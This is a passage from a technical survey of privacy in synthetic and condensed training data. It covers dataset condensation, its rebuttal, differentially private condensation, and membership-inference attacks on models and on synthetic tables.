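For example, the four records (0,0), (4,0), (2,6) and (10,2) have mean (4,2). If the method starts from the first two, whose mean is (2,0), it adds (2,2) to both and returns (2,2) and (6,2), which also have mean (4,2).

With real photographs the shift is usually tiny, because a random sample of reasonable size already has nearly the same mean as the full set. The synthetic images therefore stay close to the real ones they started from. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that condensation protects the starting images. They suggest starting from images whose membership is hard to infer, or from noise.

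When condensation starts from noise, each finished image is that noise plus the class average. On CIFAR-10, the linear method produces images that look like static over a typical background. Models trained on them still classified about 27% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

### The bound on one record's influence

Suppose the organisation removes one of the *n* images in T, and that image was not a starting point. The mean of T moves by 1/*n* of the distance between the removed image and the mean of the others. Every synthetic image moves by the same amount, which is at most 2*B*/*n* if every image, treated as a vector, has length at most *B*.

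The next assumption is that moving an input by some distance changes a model's loss on it by at most *L* times that distance. For any given model, the total loss on S then changes by at most 2*LBm*/*n*. Finally, Dong and colleagues borrow the assumption of Sablayrolles and colleagues that training produces parameters θ with a probability proportional to exp(−total loss). A small change in the total loss then makes only a small change in the probability of each possible model. If S′ is the synthetic dataset made without the image, the result is

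$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\theta\mid S)\,\big\|\,P(\theta\mid S')\big)=O\!\left(\frac{|S|}{|T|}\right),$$

where the left-hand side, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions of trained models are. The smaller S is relative to T, the less the model should depend on any one image.

Dong and colleagues describe this as similar to differential privacy, but they give no value for ε and say only that it would be proportional to |S|/|T|. The argument is looser for real networks. It relies on random networks roughly preserving distances between images, an analysis of a two-layer network, and measurements showing that the means of S and T get closer during condensation.

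### The experiments

The researchers used three image datasets: FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10, and CelebA (celebrities' faces, which the model classified by gender). They split each dataset in half, condensed one half and trained a small network on the result. S had between 0.2% and 2% as many images as T. The first attack classified an image as a member if the model's loss on it was low. The researchers scored the attack by its "attack advantage", which is twice the amount by which its accuracy exceeds 50%. Random guessing scores 0% and a perfect attack scores 100%.

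| Starting images for distribution matching | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | 78% to 84% | 50% to 68% | 37% to 53% |
| Random noise | −0.3% to 0.2% | 0.3% to 1.1% | −0.7% to −0.6% |

In the first row the attack had to separate the starting images from other members, so the high scores show how exposed the starting images were. On FashionMNIST they were more exposed than if the organisation had trained on them unaltered, in which case the attack scored 17% to 47%. Dong and colleagues suspect that condensing greyscale images adds features that networks easily memorise. Two other condensation methods gave the same pattern, with advantages of 17% to 82% when condensation started from real images and within two points of zero when it started from noise.

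They also ran LiRA against models trained on condensed images initialized from noise. For distribution matching, they repeated the whole process 256 times, condensing a new random half of the data each time, and let the attacker use the true members to set its threshold. The AUC stayed below 0.51 on all three datasets.

Dong and colleagues then compared the accuracy of condensation with that of differentially private generators on FashionMNIST. Models trained on images from distribution matching classified 81% to 86% of test images correctly. The best private generator reached 71%, with a guaranteed ε of 10. Dong and colleagues calculated an "empirical ε" of 2.30 for distribution matching from the LiRA results, and concluded that condensation was better for both privacy and accuracy.

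All of these attacks query the trained model, but the adversary also holds S, which may reveal much more. The paper's appendix contains an example of such a gap. Attacks on models trained on images from an ordinary generative adversarial network, a common type of image generator, also had advantages near zero. But when the researchers attacked the generator itself, they got an advantage of 23% on CelebA, which they cited as a weakness of such generators.

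They did not run a similar attack on the condensed images. Instead, they searched T for the faces most similar to each condensed one and found that the outlines matched but finer details, such as the shape of the eyes, did not. This makes outright copying unlikely but does not rule out membership inference.

Other researchers have since attacked condensed data directly. *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models* (2026) measures how far a candidate record lies from its nearest synthetic neighbours, since members may lie closer. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, train models on S and infer from how the loss falls which condensation method and type of network the owner used. They then train a matching network on S and use its internal outputs to infer membership.

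Chen and colleagues report that the attack infers membership and recovers sensitive images, but their test of recovery is lenient. They count a recovered image as a member if the owner's model assigns it to the intended class, and a convincing invented image could also pass.

### What the server can compute from the four points

In the example with four records, the server receives (2,2) and (6,2). Suppose it knows that (0,0) was a starting record and recognises (2,2) as the shifted version. The shift is then (2,2), and subtracting it from (6,2) gives the other starting record, (4,0). One such match exposes all the other starting records, however many there are, because they all moved by the same amount.

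Starting from noise prevents this, but the mean of S still equals the mean of T. A server that knows T has four records, and knows three of them, can compute the fourth:

$$4\cdot(4,2)-(0,0)-(4,0)-(2,6)=(10,2).$$

This is consistent with the bound. If the organisation removes (10,2) from T, each synthetic record moves by two units, a quarter of the distance between (10,2) and the mean of the other three records. With 5,000 records, it would move far less. But the linear method adds no noise to the mean, so a server that holds S can in principle detect a move of any size. The event "the mean of S is (4,2)" has probability 1 when T includes (10,2) and 0 when it doesn't, so the method satisfies the definition of differential privacy only if δ = 1.

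The bound depends on randomness from training the downstream model. The server does that training itself after receiving S, so the randomness does not hide anything from the server.

Few real servers would know every record but one. Practical condensation also uses deep networks and stops before the averages match exactly, so this arithmetic would not recover photographs from its output. Still, the example shows that the guarantee Dong and colleagues proved does not protect T from a server that holds S, even in their simplified setting.

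### The rebuttal: a faulty baseline and better alternatives

*No Free Lunch in "Privacy for Free"* (Carlini, Feldman and Nasr, 2022) disputes both the experiments and the theory. Carlini and Nasr had also worked on LiRA.

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr object mainly to the baseline used in the experiments. Dong and colleagues compared condensation with a naive scheme that uses a random 1% of the real images as S. On CIFAR-10, they reported an attack advantage of 92.8% for the naive scheme and 1.06% for distribution matching from noise. These figures come from different tests. For distribution matching, the attacker had to classify images from the whole dataset. For the naive scheme, it had to classify only the published images and an equal number of others, which is much easier. When Carlini, Feldman and Nasr tested the naive scheme on the whole dataset, the attack advantage was 1.6%. The margin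 of error on the figure for distribution matching is 1.2 points, so the difference between the two schemes is not significant.

The naive scheme sends the server real photographs, yet it scores close to zero on this test because the attacker learns nothing about the 99% of members that were left out, and they dominate the average. A score near zero is therefore very weak evidence of privacy.

The LiRA results are stronger evidence for the claim. If a random sample of the private images were published, LiRA's true positive rate should be well above its false positive rate, even when the latter is low, because the attacker can identify the published images with few mistakes. Dong and colleagues report that for images condensed from noise, the two rates stayed close, even at a false positive rate of about 1 in 10,000. Condensing from noise may therefore protect people better than publishing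 a sample of their photographs, at least against an attacker who uses only the model.

The rebuttal also objects to the words "for free" because condensation reduces accuracy. Distribution matching reached 59% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the best models trained on the full dataset exceed 96%. Newer condensation methods lose much less accuracy. Chen and colleagues cite one that reached 85.5% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than the 84.8% from training on the real images. But it needed 10,000 synthetic images, a fifth the size of the original dataset, and the bound of order |S|/|T| weakens as S grows.

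Carlini, Feldman and Nasr then compared distribution matching on CIFAR-10 with models trained directly on the real images using DP-SGD:

| Method | Accuracy | Guaranteed ε | Attack advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | 59% | None | 1.06 ± 1.2% |
| DP-SGD, same network | 61% | 8 | 2.8 ± 0.8% |
| DP-SGD, same network, very little noise | 77% | Over 5,000 | 3.0 ± 1.0% |
| DP-SGD, two earlier published models | 64% and 66% | 2 | Below 0.8% |

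They conclude that distribution matching is never better on any measure. That is slightly too strong for the comparison with models that use the same network, because those models had a higher measured attack advantage, though the difference was within the margin of error. The conclusion does hold for the two earlier models, which were more accurate and also had a meaningful guarantee.

However, a hospital that rents a server can't use DP-SGD as a direct substitute, because DP-SGD needs the real records wherever training takes place. The hospital must either train the model itself or give the server the records.

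### Why an empirical epsilon is not a guarantee

Dong and colleagues obtained their empirical ε from the formula

$$\hat\varepsilon=\ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}} .$$

A value of 2.30 means that at some threshold the attack's true positive rate was ten times its false positive rate. Differential privacy limits this ratio to e^ε, ignoring δ, so the true ε must be at least 2.30. It could be larger by any amount, and a better attack might reveal this. The four points show that no finite ε is large enough for the linear method.

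The private generator's guaranteed ε of 10 is an upper bound, so its true ε may be much smaller. Since the 2.30 for condensation is a lower bound, comparing the two figures can't show which method is more private. A fair comparison would run the same attack on both methods or compare a guarantee for each.

A lower bound also depends on how good the attack was. *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models* gives the limit that differential privacy sets on the attack advantage:

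$$\text{advantage}\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}+\delta .$$

On FashionMNIST, the highest average advantage of the simple loss attack against distribution matching from noise was 0.18%. Ignoring δ, this implies only that ε is at least 0.004. LiRA gave a lower bound of 2.30 for the same method on the same dataset. An unsuccessful attack therefore doesn't certify privacy, because a stronger attack may reveal more leakage.

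The rebuttal also objects that Dong and colleagues read the figure from a single point on the curve without a confidence interval, whereas earlier work that estimates ε from attacks requires 95% confidence. It adds that their FashionMNIST test had 30,000 non-members, so the attack makes one false accusation at the lowest measurable false positive rate. A ratio of ten at that point would be based on about ten correct accusations.

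The other problem is that the figure is an average. Suppose an attack can tell with certainty who is a member within some recognisable tenth of the population, and flips a coin for everyone else. Its true positive rate is 55% and its false positive rate is 45%, so the empirical ε is ln(55/45), or about 0.2. This looks like very strong privacy, even though the attack is always right about a tenth of the population.

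Carlini, Feldman and Nasr built two versions of CIFAR-10 to show how much an average can hide. In one they kept only one image of a certain class, and in the other they kept that image and a second one. They condensed each version many times, starting from noise, and trained models on the results. By querying each model about the second image, they could always tell which version it came from. The two versions differ by a single record, so differential privacy with a small ε would have made this perfect accuracy impossible.

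The test is artificial. It also doesn't meet the bound's condition that S be much smaller than T, because the class had more synthetic images than real ones. But a hospital that condenses its records separately for each diagnosis could easily have a disease with only one or two patients.

### The rebuttal: the theory

Carlini, Feldman and Nasr argue that the linear method is too simple to be useful. It leaves real starting images almost unchanged. When it starts from noise and T has been shifted to have a mean of zero, as is common, S does not depend on T. They conclude that the method could not noticeably improve what a model learns from the starting images. This is slightly overstated, since the 27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 suggests that the class averages carry some information. The full method, to which the proof does not apply, reaches 59%.

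Their more serious objection is that the proof assumes much of what it sets out to show. It assumes that training chooses parameters with a probability proportional to exp(−total loss). That is already a differentially private procedure, called the exponential mechanism, and its ε is twice the range of the loss. If training worked this way and the loss had a limited range, a model trained directly on the real images would be private too, without any condensation. Sablayrolles and colleagues had used the assumption only to compare attacks, so no one's privacy depended on it. Ordinary training also does not satisfy the assumption, as Suri and colleagues objected.

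Dong, Zhao and Lyu do not appear to have published a reply. The conference proceedings and Sony AI's page about the paper carry the original abstract without a correction. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025), which tested condensation again, thanks a Bo Zhao, presumably the same person, for discussing its early experiments.

### Condensation with a real guarantee

Zheng and Li (2024) accept the rebuttal and propose two methods that add the missing noise in *Differentially Private Dataset Condensation*. They presented the methods at a workshop of NDSS, a computer security conference.

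The linear method, which is light enough to run on a phone, makes each synthetic image from a noisy average. It picks about 50 real images of one class at random, sums them, adds Gaussian noise to every pixel of the sum, and divides by 50. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise left in the finished image has a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the image looks like pure static to a person. The server never receives an exact mean, so it can no longer solve for a missing record as it could with the four points.

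The nonlinear method adapts distribution matching. Each round has four steps:

1. It passes a random sample of real images through a random network.
2. It shortens any list of features whose length, as a vector, exceeds 1, so that no image can count for too much.
3. It adds the lists together and adds Gaussian noise to the sum.
4. It adjusts the synthetic images, which start as noise, so that their features move towards the noisy sum.

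Only the noisy sums depend on the real images, so adjusting the synthetic images is post-processing and adds no privacy loss. The loss builds up over 10,000 rounds, and Zheng and Li track it with Rényi accounting. Each image belongs to only one class, so the total loss for the dataset is the largest total for any class.

The table gives the accuracy of small networks trained on 50 synthetic images per class, with δ = 10⁻⁵ for the private methods. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits. DP-MERF and DP-Sinkhorn are earlier private generators.

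| Method | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching, no guarantee | 98.4% | 86.9% | 59.7% | 84.1% |
| Nonlinear method, default noise | 97.4% (ε = 6.12) | 82.7% (ε = 5.45) | 52.7% (ε = 6.72) | 80.7% (ε = 0.71) |
| Nonlinear method, ε = 1 | 95.3% | 78.8% | 42.4% | 81.5% |
| Linear method, ε = 1 | 85.8% | 63.6% | 25.5% | 69.6% |
| DP-MERF, ε = 1 | 84.8% | 63.1% | 17.1% | 69.3% |
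| DP-Sinkhorn, ε = 1 | 55.4% | 43.2% | 12.6% | 64.0% |

The accuracy lost to the guarantee varies a great deal. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by 7 points at ε = 6.72 and by 17 at ε = 1. By itself, ε = 6.72 guarantees little protection, since it allows an attack a true positive rate of up to 83% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. On CelebA, a strong guarantee lowers accuracy by only about 3 points. CelebA has many more images per class, so the method picks each one less often and needs less noise to hide it. A hospital would benefit in the same way only if it had many patients in each category.

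Zheng, Dasu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Noise Efficiency in Privacy-preserving Dataset Distillation*, reduced the loss of accuracy further. The nonlinear method of Zheng and Li needs a new noisy measurement of the real images for each adjustment of the synthetic ones. Zheng, Dasu and colleagues take 10,000 noisy measurements first and reuse them for 200,000 adjustments, with no additional privacy loss. They also measure only the combinations of features that vary most among images from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, so that less of the signal is lost in the noise. On CIFAR-10, at ε = 1 and with 50 images per class, their method reached 52.3% accuracy, compared with 42.3% for the nonlinear method and 60.6% for distribution matching without privacy.

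The second improvement needs auxiliary images that resemble the private ones. For medical scans and other specialised images, the organisation may have to use part of its privacy budget to train a private generator to supply them. Zheng and colleagues expect this improvement to help less when a specialised dataset is small.

These results are below the 64% and 66% that DP-SGD had reached on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, and Zheng and Li accept that their methods may not match its accuracy. For them, the advantage is that a server that receives a private synthetic dataset can train and compare any number of models under the same guarantee, including models whose design its operator wants to keep secret from the hospital. Several hospitals can also each send a synthetic dataset to one server, which can train a single model on all of them without receiving anyone's records.

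## Attacks on models trained only on synthetic images

Most methods of making synthetic training images come without a privacy guarantee, so researchers have to test their privacy with attacks. One of the most careful tests is *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?*, which Yunpeng Zhao and Jie Zhang presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2025. They replaced a set of private images in four ways, trained models on the replacements and attacked the models. Depending on the method, the attack identified between almost none and nearly three-quarters of the most exposed private images.

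### How the test works

The design comes from *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024), the source of the earlier 99.9% figure for one highly exposed image. Aerni and colleagues had to train 20,000 models to measure each image's exposure. The most exposed images were mislabelled, such as people labelled "truck", or unusual, such as a boat on land. Training that many models for every method is impractical, so the researchers suggest planting canaries, which are deliberately unusual records that stand in for the most exposed ones.

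Zhao and Zhang applied this to CIFAR-10 as follows.

1. They picked 500 of the 50,000 training images at random and gave each a wrong label, so that a frog might become a "ship". These were the canaries.
2. They made 32 versions of the private dataset. Every version had the other 49,500 images and half of the canaries, so each canary was in 16 versions.
3. They ran the whole method on each version and trained a standard image classifier on the result.
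4. They took one classifier as the target and used the others as shadow models for LiRA, which guessed which canaries the target's private dataset had contained. Each classifier served as the target in turn.

A classifier that has memorised the mislabelled frog gives "ship" a high score, while one trained without it predicts "frog". The wrong labels on these canaries are random, so a classifier can't infer one from the others. Aerni and colleagues found that using 500 canaries and 64 models gave nearly the same result as attacking the single most exposed image. Using the 500 most exposed genuine images instead gave a true positive rate of only 63%.

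With 32 classifiers and 500 canaries, the attack makes 16,000 guesses, half of them about canaries that were absent. A false positive rate of 0.1% allows eight false positives in total, and random guessing would achieve a true positive rate of 0.1%.

| What the final model learned from | Accuracy | Canaries caught at 0.1% false positives | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All private images, no protection | 94.78% | 100% | 1× |
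| A selected subset of private images | 92.57% | 72.94% | 2.9× |
| Data-free distillation from a teacher | 92.09% | 43.38% | 2.9× |
| Images from a fine-tuned diffusion model | 82.64% | 12.65% | 385.4× |
| Condensed images (trajectory matching from outside images) | 80.42% | 0.18% | 39.7× |
| All private images, DP-SGD, higher accuracy | 90.36% | 9.31% | 1.9× |
| All private images, DP-SGD, lower accuracy | 83.26% | 0.40% | 0.4× |

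### Selecting a subset

Subset selection keeps 20,000 of the private images, so a server that received the result would hold private images rather than synthetic data in the usual sense. The version in the table keeps the images that a model repeatedly learns and then forgets during training. The canaries are mislabelled images, which behave this way, so the method kept 74% of the canaries, whereas random selection kept about 40%. Since the attack caught 72.94% of all canaries, it must have caught nearly every one that the method kept.

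Selection also made some ordinary images much easier to identify as members of the smaller dataset, although they had been safe when the model trained on the full one.

Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires*, report a related effect when the training set mixes real and synthetic images. They added four generated images for every real photograph in a dataset with 100 classes. The share of real photographs that an attack correctly identified as training data, at a 0.1% false positive rate, rose from 12% to 21.2%. They attribute this to slight differences between generated images and photographs, which make the few real ones outliers that the model has to memorise. Results for purely synthetic training therefore don't carry over to a hospital that adds some real scans, for example from patients who consented. The server would already hold those scans, but anyone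 who later received the model could identify the patients more easily.

### Condensing the images

Zhao and Zhang condensed the private images into 10,000 synthetic ones using four methods. One is distribution matching, the method behind the 2022 claim. Another, gradient matching, adjusts the synthetic images until they change a model's parameters the same way real images do. The other two, MTT and DATM, are forms of trajectory matching. They record the path that a model's parameters take while it trains on the private images, then adjust the synthetic images until a model trained on them follows the same path.

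Each method can start from private images, random noise or outside images. The outside images came from CINIC-10, a public dataset with the same ten classes. The table omits the combinations whose models were too inaccurate to be useful.

| Method | Starting images | Accuracy | All canaries caught | Starting canaries caught | Other canaries caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | Private | 84.33% | 18.02% | 88.89% | 0.16% |
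| Distribution matching | Noise | 72.52% | 0.24% | n/a | n/a |
| Distribution matching | Outside | 75.00% | 0.18% | n/a | n/a |
| Gradient matching | Private | 84.43% | 17.74% | 88.70% | 0.09% |
| MTT | Private | 81.81% | 1.51% | 7.02% | 0.11% |
| MTT | Outside | 80.42% | 0.18% | n/a | n/a |
| DATM | Private | 84.54% | 1.29% | 36.05% | 0.24% |

As in 2022, nearly all of the measured leakage came from the starting images. DATM's overall score of 1.29% is misleadingly low because it started from few of the canaries, and the attack caught more than a third of those. The overall rate is a weighted average of the last two columns, so the figures imply that only about 3% of the canaries were starting images for DATM, compared with about a fifth for the other three methods.

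The other canaries left almost no trace. Zhao and Zhang explain that distribution matching uses untrained random networks, which can't memorise anything, and that 500 canaries among 50,000 images barely change an average. The other methods copy only the early and middle stages of training, before a model has memorised the wrong labels. This also weakens the test, because models learn mislabelled images late, so these images may be poor evidence about private images that influence a model sooner.

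### Condensed images that resemble private ones

MTT scored only 1.51% when it started from private images. But when Zhao and Zhang compared them side by side, each synthetic image looked almost the same as the private image it had started from. A server that received the synthetic images could recognise the people in them without a statistical attack.

The attack missed this because it tested the model on the original picture, whereas the model had memorised the altered copy, including its wrong label. The model mostly gave the original its correct label, as it would have done if the canary had been absent. Zhao and Zhang suggest that trajectory matching distorts the images in an unusual way. LiRA normally allows for flipped and cropped versions of a training image, but not for such distortions.

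Starting the synthetic images from outside images removed their resemblance to the private ones but slightly reduced accuracy. Zhao and Zhang checked for resemblance by using a network designed to detect copied pictures to retrieve the three most similar private images for each of a selection of synthetic ones, and they saw no obvious likeness. This is good evidence against copying in those examples, but the server could also look for statistical traces too small to see. The nearest-neighbour attack in *Democratising Clinical AI through Dataset Condensation for Classical Clinical Models* is one test for such traces.

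### Distilled images that carry a teacher's memory

Images that look nothing like the private ones can leak too. Data-free distillation works as follows.

1. The organisation trains a teacher model on the private images.
2. A generator invents images and adjusts them until they produce the same averages and variances inside the teacher as the private images did.
3. The teacher gives each invented image a score for every class.
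4. A student model learns to reproduce those scores.

Here, steps 2 to 4 repeat for 240 rounds, each with 256 new images. The method is "data-free" because only the first step uses the private images.

The attack identified 43.38% of the canaries, even though the student model was not trained on any of them. Aerni and colleagues had earlier identified 72.2% with a different network. In their study, data-free distillation appeared to be one of the most private of five defences when they averaged over ordinary images, but it was the second worst on canaries.

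In an example from Zhao and Zhang, a synthetic image had a structural similarity of only 0.17 to a canary, on a scale where identical images score 1, but the teacher's scores for the two images had a correlation of nearly 0.999. By learning to reproduce the teacher's scores for the synthetic image, the student also learned something about how the teacher responded to the canary.

The student's predicted labels show little sign of this. The teacher gave the wrong label to every canary it had trained on, whereas the student did so for only 5.28% of them. LiRA can still detect memory that survives distillation because it compares scores, and the wrong class can score unusually high without coming first. For example, a student might rate a picture 95% "frog" and 4% "ship", when it would have given "ship" only 0.1% if the teacher had never seen the canary.

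Jagielski and colleagues found that leakage through a teacher grows when the student's training images resemble the teacher's. Data-free distillation aims for images that match the teacher's training images statistically, even if they don't look like them. Jagielski and colleagues also found that the records most exposed in the teacher tended to be the most exposed in the student, so training the teacher with differential privacy should help. The same seems to be true of language models. *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that the attacks that worked best on teachers at low false positive rates also worked best on their students.

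Researchers still treat noisy-looking images as evidence of privacy. *Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation* (2026) provides a real guarantee by adding differential privacy to data-free distillation, but it also presents the noise in the generated images as a sign of protection. In one variant, the guarantee does not cover the private images. The paper notes that the generated images are still noisy and suggests that data-free distillation is probably protective in itself, but the results on canaries contradict this.

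### What the server gains from holding the images

Zhao and Zhang's attacker could only query the final model, so their figures are lower bounds for a server that also has the synthetic images. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of image generators, attacked both the synthetic images and a classifier trained on them. They used photographs of celebrities, photographs of skin diseases, and chest X-rays. Their attack on the synthetic images measured how closely each candidate resembled its nearest matches among them, and their attack on the classifier used its loss on the candidate. They assumed in both cases that the attacker already knew some members and non-members, and they reported true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

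Chung and colleagues fine-tuned diffusion models with LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of added parameters. For these models, the attack on the images caught 8.7% of the celebrities and the attack on the classifier caught 1.2%. For skin diseases, the figures were 7.9% and 4.4%. For X-rays, the attack on the classifier caught more, 40.6% compared with 15.3% for the attack on the images. They conclude that releasing the images may be safer than releasing the classifier when all the images look alike, as X-rays do.

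That advice does not apply when synthetic images are uploaded to a server, because the server can train such a classifier itself. The 15.3% result shows that comparing similarities is a weak attack on X-rays, but the images may still be unsafe to send.

The highest success rates against condensed images come from the 2026 attack by Chen and colleagues described earlier. For DATM on CIFAR-10, they report true positive rates of about 50% to 78% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with the 1.29% Zhao and Zhang had found. For another recent condensation method, the attack's success fell from 53.1% to 3.3% when Chen and colleagues left out the internal outputs of the network they had trained on the synthetic images. The advantage therefore seems to come from white-box access to a model that any server could train.

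However, the experiment may not have measured membership. Chen and colleagues say they condensed 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images and used the other 20% as examples of members when training the attack, but that 20% had no influence on the synthetic dataset. The rest of the attack's training data came from CINIC-10, which includes shrunken pictures from a different collection. The attack may therefore have learned to tell which collection a picture came from.

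Coscia, Ferrari and colleagues (2025) warn about this problem in *Synthetic and (Un)Secure*. If all the members are animals and all the non-members are vehicles, an attack can score well just by recognising animals. In their tests on Stable Diffusion, attacks worked well when the attacker's data closely matched the training data and much less well when it did not. A simple check on Chen and colleagues' result would be to run the attack on CIFAR-10 images that went into the condensation and on others that didn't. If it flagged both groups as members equally often, it would be detecting whether an image came from CIFAR-10, not whether it was used in the condensation. Until someone runs such a test, the figures give reason to distrust the low scores for condensed images but don't measure how much those images leak.

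### Canaries that a generator can ignore

Zhao and Zhang generated images from their fine-tuned diffusion model in two ways. In image-to-image generation, the model received a private image and a text prompt, and produced a variation that kept the original label. The 12.65% leakage came from this method. In text-to-image generation, the model received only a prompt, and the attack did little better than guessing. Because these tests required so much computation, Zhao and Zhang trained only 16 classifiers for them, which allows just four false accusations at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

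The text-to-image result is encouraging, but mislabelled canaries are poorly suited to testing it. They are normally easy to detect because a model memorises their wrong labels, but text-to-image generation doesn't pass on the labels of individual private images. Zhao and Zhang also note that Stable Diffusion learned from so many public images that a few wrong labels barely affect it. A patient with an unusual face or a rare tumour might be much more exposed than these canaries.

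Aerni and colleagues had found this problem in self-supervised learning, where a model learns from images without labels, so mislabelling an image has no effect on training. When they instead used unrelated pictures from another dataset as canaries, a white-box attack detected up to 65% of them, more than twice its rate on mislabelled images. Nobody appears to have repeated the text-to-image test with such canaries.

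Chung and colleagues also tried LiRA with 100 mislabelled canaries, and found less leakage from two fine-tuned diffusion models than from a DP-SGD baseline. They suggest that making three synthetic images from each real one reduces memorisation of any single image. But their shadow models differed in whether a canary was labelled correctly, so the test measures whether a classifier reveals an image's label, not whether the image was in the private dataset.

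Some researchers already propose generators without formal privacy for very sensitive pictures. Archbold, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting and Preserving Protest Dynamics for Responsible Analysis*, replace photographs of protesters with images from a generative adversarial network that receives only annotations, such as whether a scene is violent. They say plainly that this gives no guarantee and that the risk grows with the number of images generated. They also cite a theoretical result that such a network has a weak form of differential privacy. If it trains on *m* images and generates *n*, then

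$$\delta=\frac{O(n/m)}{\varepsilon(1-e^{-\varepsilon})}.$$

This guarantee is too weak to protect protesters because δ is too large. It should be below 1/*m*, but a useful training set needs thousands of images, which makes δ thousands of times larger than that, up to a constant factor.

### The comparison with DP-SGD

Zhao and Zhang conclude that none of the four approaches balances privacy, accuracy and computing time better than DP-SGD. Condensing from outside images leaked slightly less than the more private DP-SGD model, at 0.18% against 0.40%, but it was about three points less accurate and took around 100 times as long. Data-free distillation was nearly two points more accurate than the better DP-SGD model but leaked over four times as much. DP-SGD may not do much better at that level of accuracy, since Aerni and colleagues found that it also stopped giving reasonable protection when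 they raised its accuracy to about 92%. A model may need to memorise images similar to the rarest ones in CIFAR-10 to classify those correctly.

The DP-SGD models had no meaningful guarantee either. Zhao and Zhang added so little noise that ε was about 44 million for the more private model and 180 million for the more accurate one. Aerni and colleagues defend such comparisons, arguing that it is fair to judge every method by how well it resists attacks because the competing methods have no guarantee at all. The 0.40% comes from one attack, so a stronger one could raise it.

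Chung and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about DP-SGD. On skin diseases, a classifier trained on images from a fine-tuned diffusion model was 74.0% accurate and leaked 4.4% at a false positive rate of 1%. One trained on the real photographs without added noise was 73.4% accurate and leaked 5.6%. Adding noise generally lowered accuracy further, by an average of 9.0 points for darker skin and 6.9 points for lighter skin. With synthetic images, the average losses were 2.1 points for darker skin and 4.9 points for lighter skin.

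These accuracy results favour synthetic images, but the privacy results are weaker evidence. The attack identified only 5.6% of members even when the classifier had trained on their photographs without protection, so it could hardly have shown a large benefit from any defence. By contrast, Zhao and Zhang's attack identified every canary when there was no protection.

DP-SGD protects patients from a rented server only if the hospital trains the model itself. In Zhao and Zhang's tests, this would have been faster than making synthetic images. The more private DP-SGD model took less than half as long as ordinary training, while condensing the images took about 40 times as long as ordinary training and the diffusion model took 385 times as long. A hospital with enough computing power to make such images could usually train a model of the size tested itself. Uploading synthetic images makes more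 sense when the final model is too large for the hospital to train.

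## Attacks on synthetic tables of personal records

The server can read every synthetic row it receives, so the most direct test of privacy is to attack those rows. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso began systematic testing of such attacks in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022), which adapted shadow models to generators of tables. They attacked five outlying records and five chosen at random. In *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023) report that four of the outliers were vulnerable, while the fifth and all the random records were almost perfectly protected. Later attacks have also worked on ordinary records, though some studies have found hardly any leakage.

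### Detecting membership in a table

In an attack with shadow generators, the attacker runs the hospital's type of generator on many shadow datasets of similar real records, with the target in half of the datasets. In each synthetic output, the attacker counts the rows that match the target on a few attributes, such as age and occupation, or age, town and marital status. The attacker then trains a classifier to predict from these counts whether the target was present, and applies it to the counts from S.

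*Synthetic is all you need* (Guépin, Meeus and colleagues, 2023) used 2,000 shadow datasets for each attack and up to 100,000 different counts. The counts suit generators designed to preserve marginals, the frequencies of combinations of values in a few columns.

The attacker has to know how the hospital's generator works and needs many similar real records. In *ReMIA*, Scassola, Coser and Saccani (2026) describe one such test that used 75,000 records in total to attack datasets of only 1,000. They work for a company that sells synthetic data, and they propose a test that needs less computing because it runs the generator only twice. Heavy computing is a serious problem for a hospital that wants to check its own data. A cloud provider has plenty of computing power, so the lack of similar records would probably hinder it more.

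Guépin and colleagues avoided that obstacle with an attacker who fits a new generator to S and builds the shadow datasets from records that generator produces. They tested the attack on British and US census data, using Synthpop (a generator based on decision trees) and BayNet (one based on a network of conditional probabilities). They targeted the ten most isolated records in each dataset.

| What the attacker builds shadow datasets from | Average accuracy |
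|---|---|
| Records from a generator fitted to S | 62.8% |
| 20,000 records from the hospital's generator | 65.5% |
| Similar real records | 77.1% |
| Synthetic records made without the target (artificial test) | 85.8% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so an accusation based on S alone would rest on weak evidence, even for these exposed people. The last row suggests that the attack could improve. If the target was among the source records, S already carries a trace of the target's record, and so do all the shadow datasets built from S, including those meant to represent the target's absence. The classifier then learns from a fainter difference than the one it has to detect. The artificial test removes the trace, which a real server cannot do directly. Guépin and colleagues suggest deleting the synthetic records closest to the target before building the shadow datasets, though this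 could introduce its own bias.

Density attacks are simpler. They look at how many synthetic records lie close to the target, because a generator that has overfitted tends to produce too many records near its training data. A common type of patient will have many synthetic neighbours in any case, so the better versions compare two densities:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{p_S(x)}{p_R(x)},$$

where *p*_S(*x*) is the density of synthetic records around the target *x* and *p*_R(*x*) is the density of real people around it, estimated from a reference dataset. A score of 3 means that records like the target are three times as common in S as in the population. The attacker does not need to know which generator the hospital used, but it does need the reference data. In one experiment with DOMIAS, an attack of this type, the researchers used 10,000 reference records to test a generator trained on 500,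 according to Scassola and colleagues.

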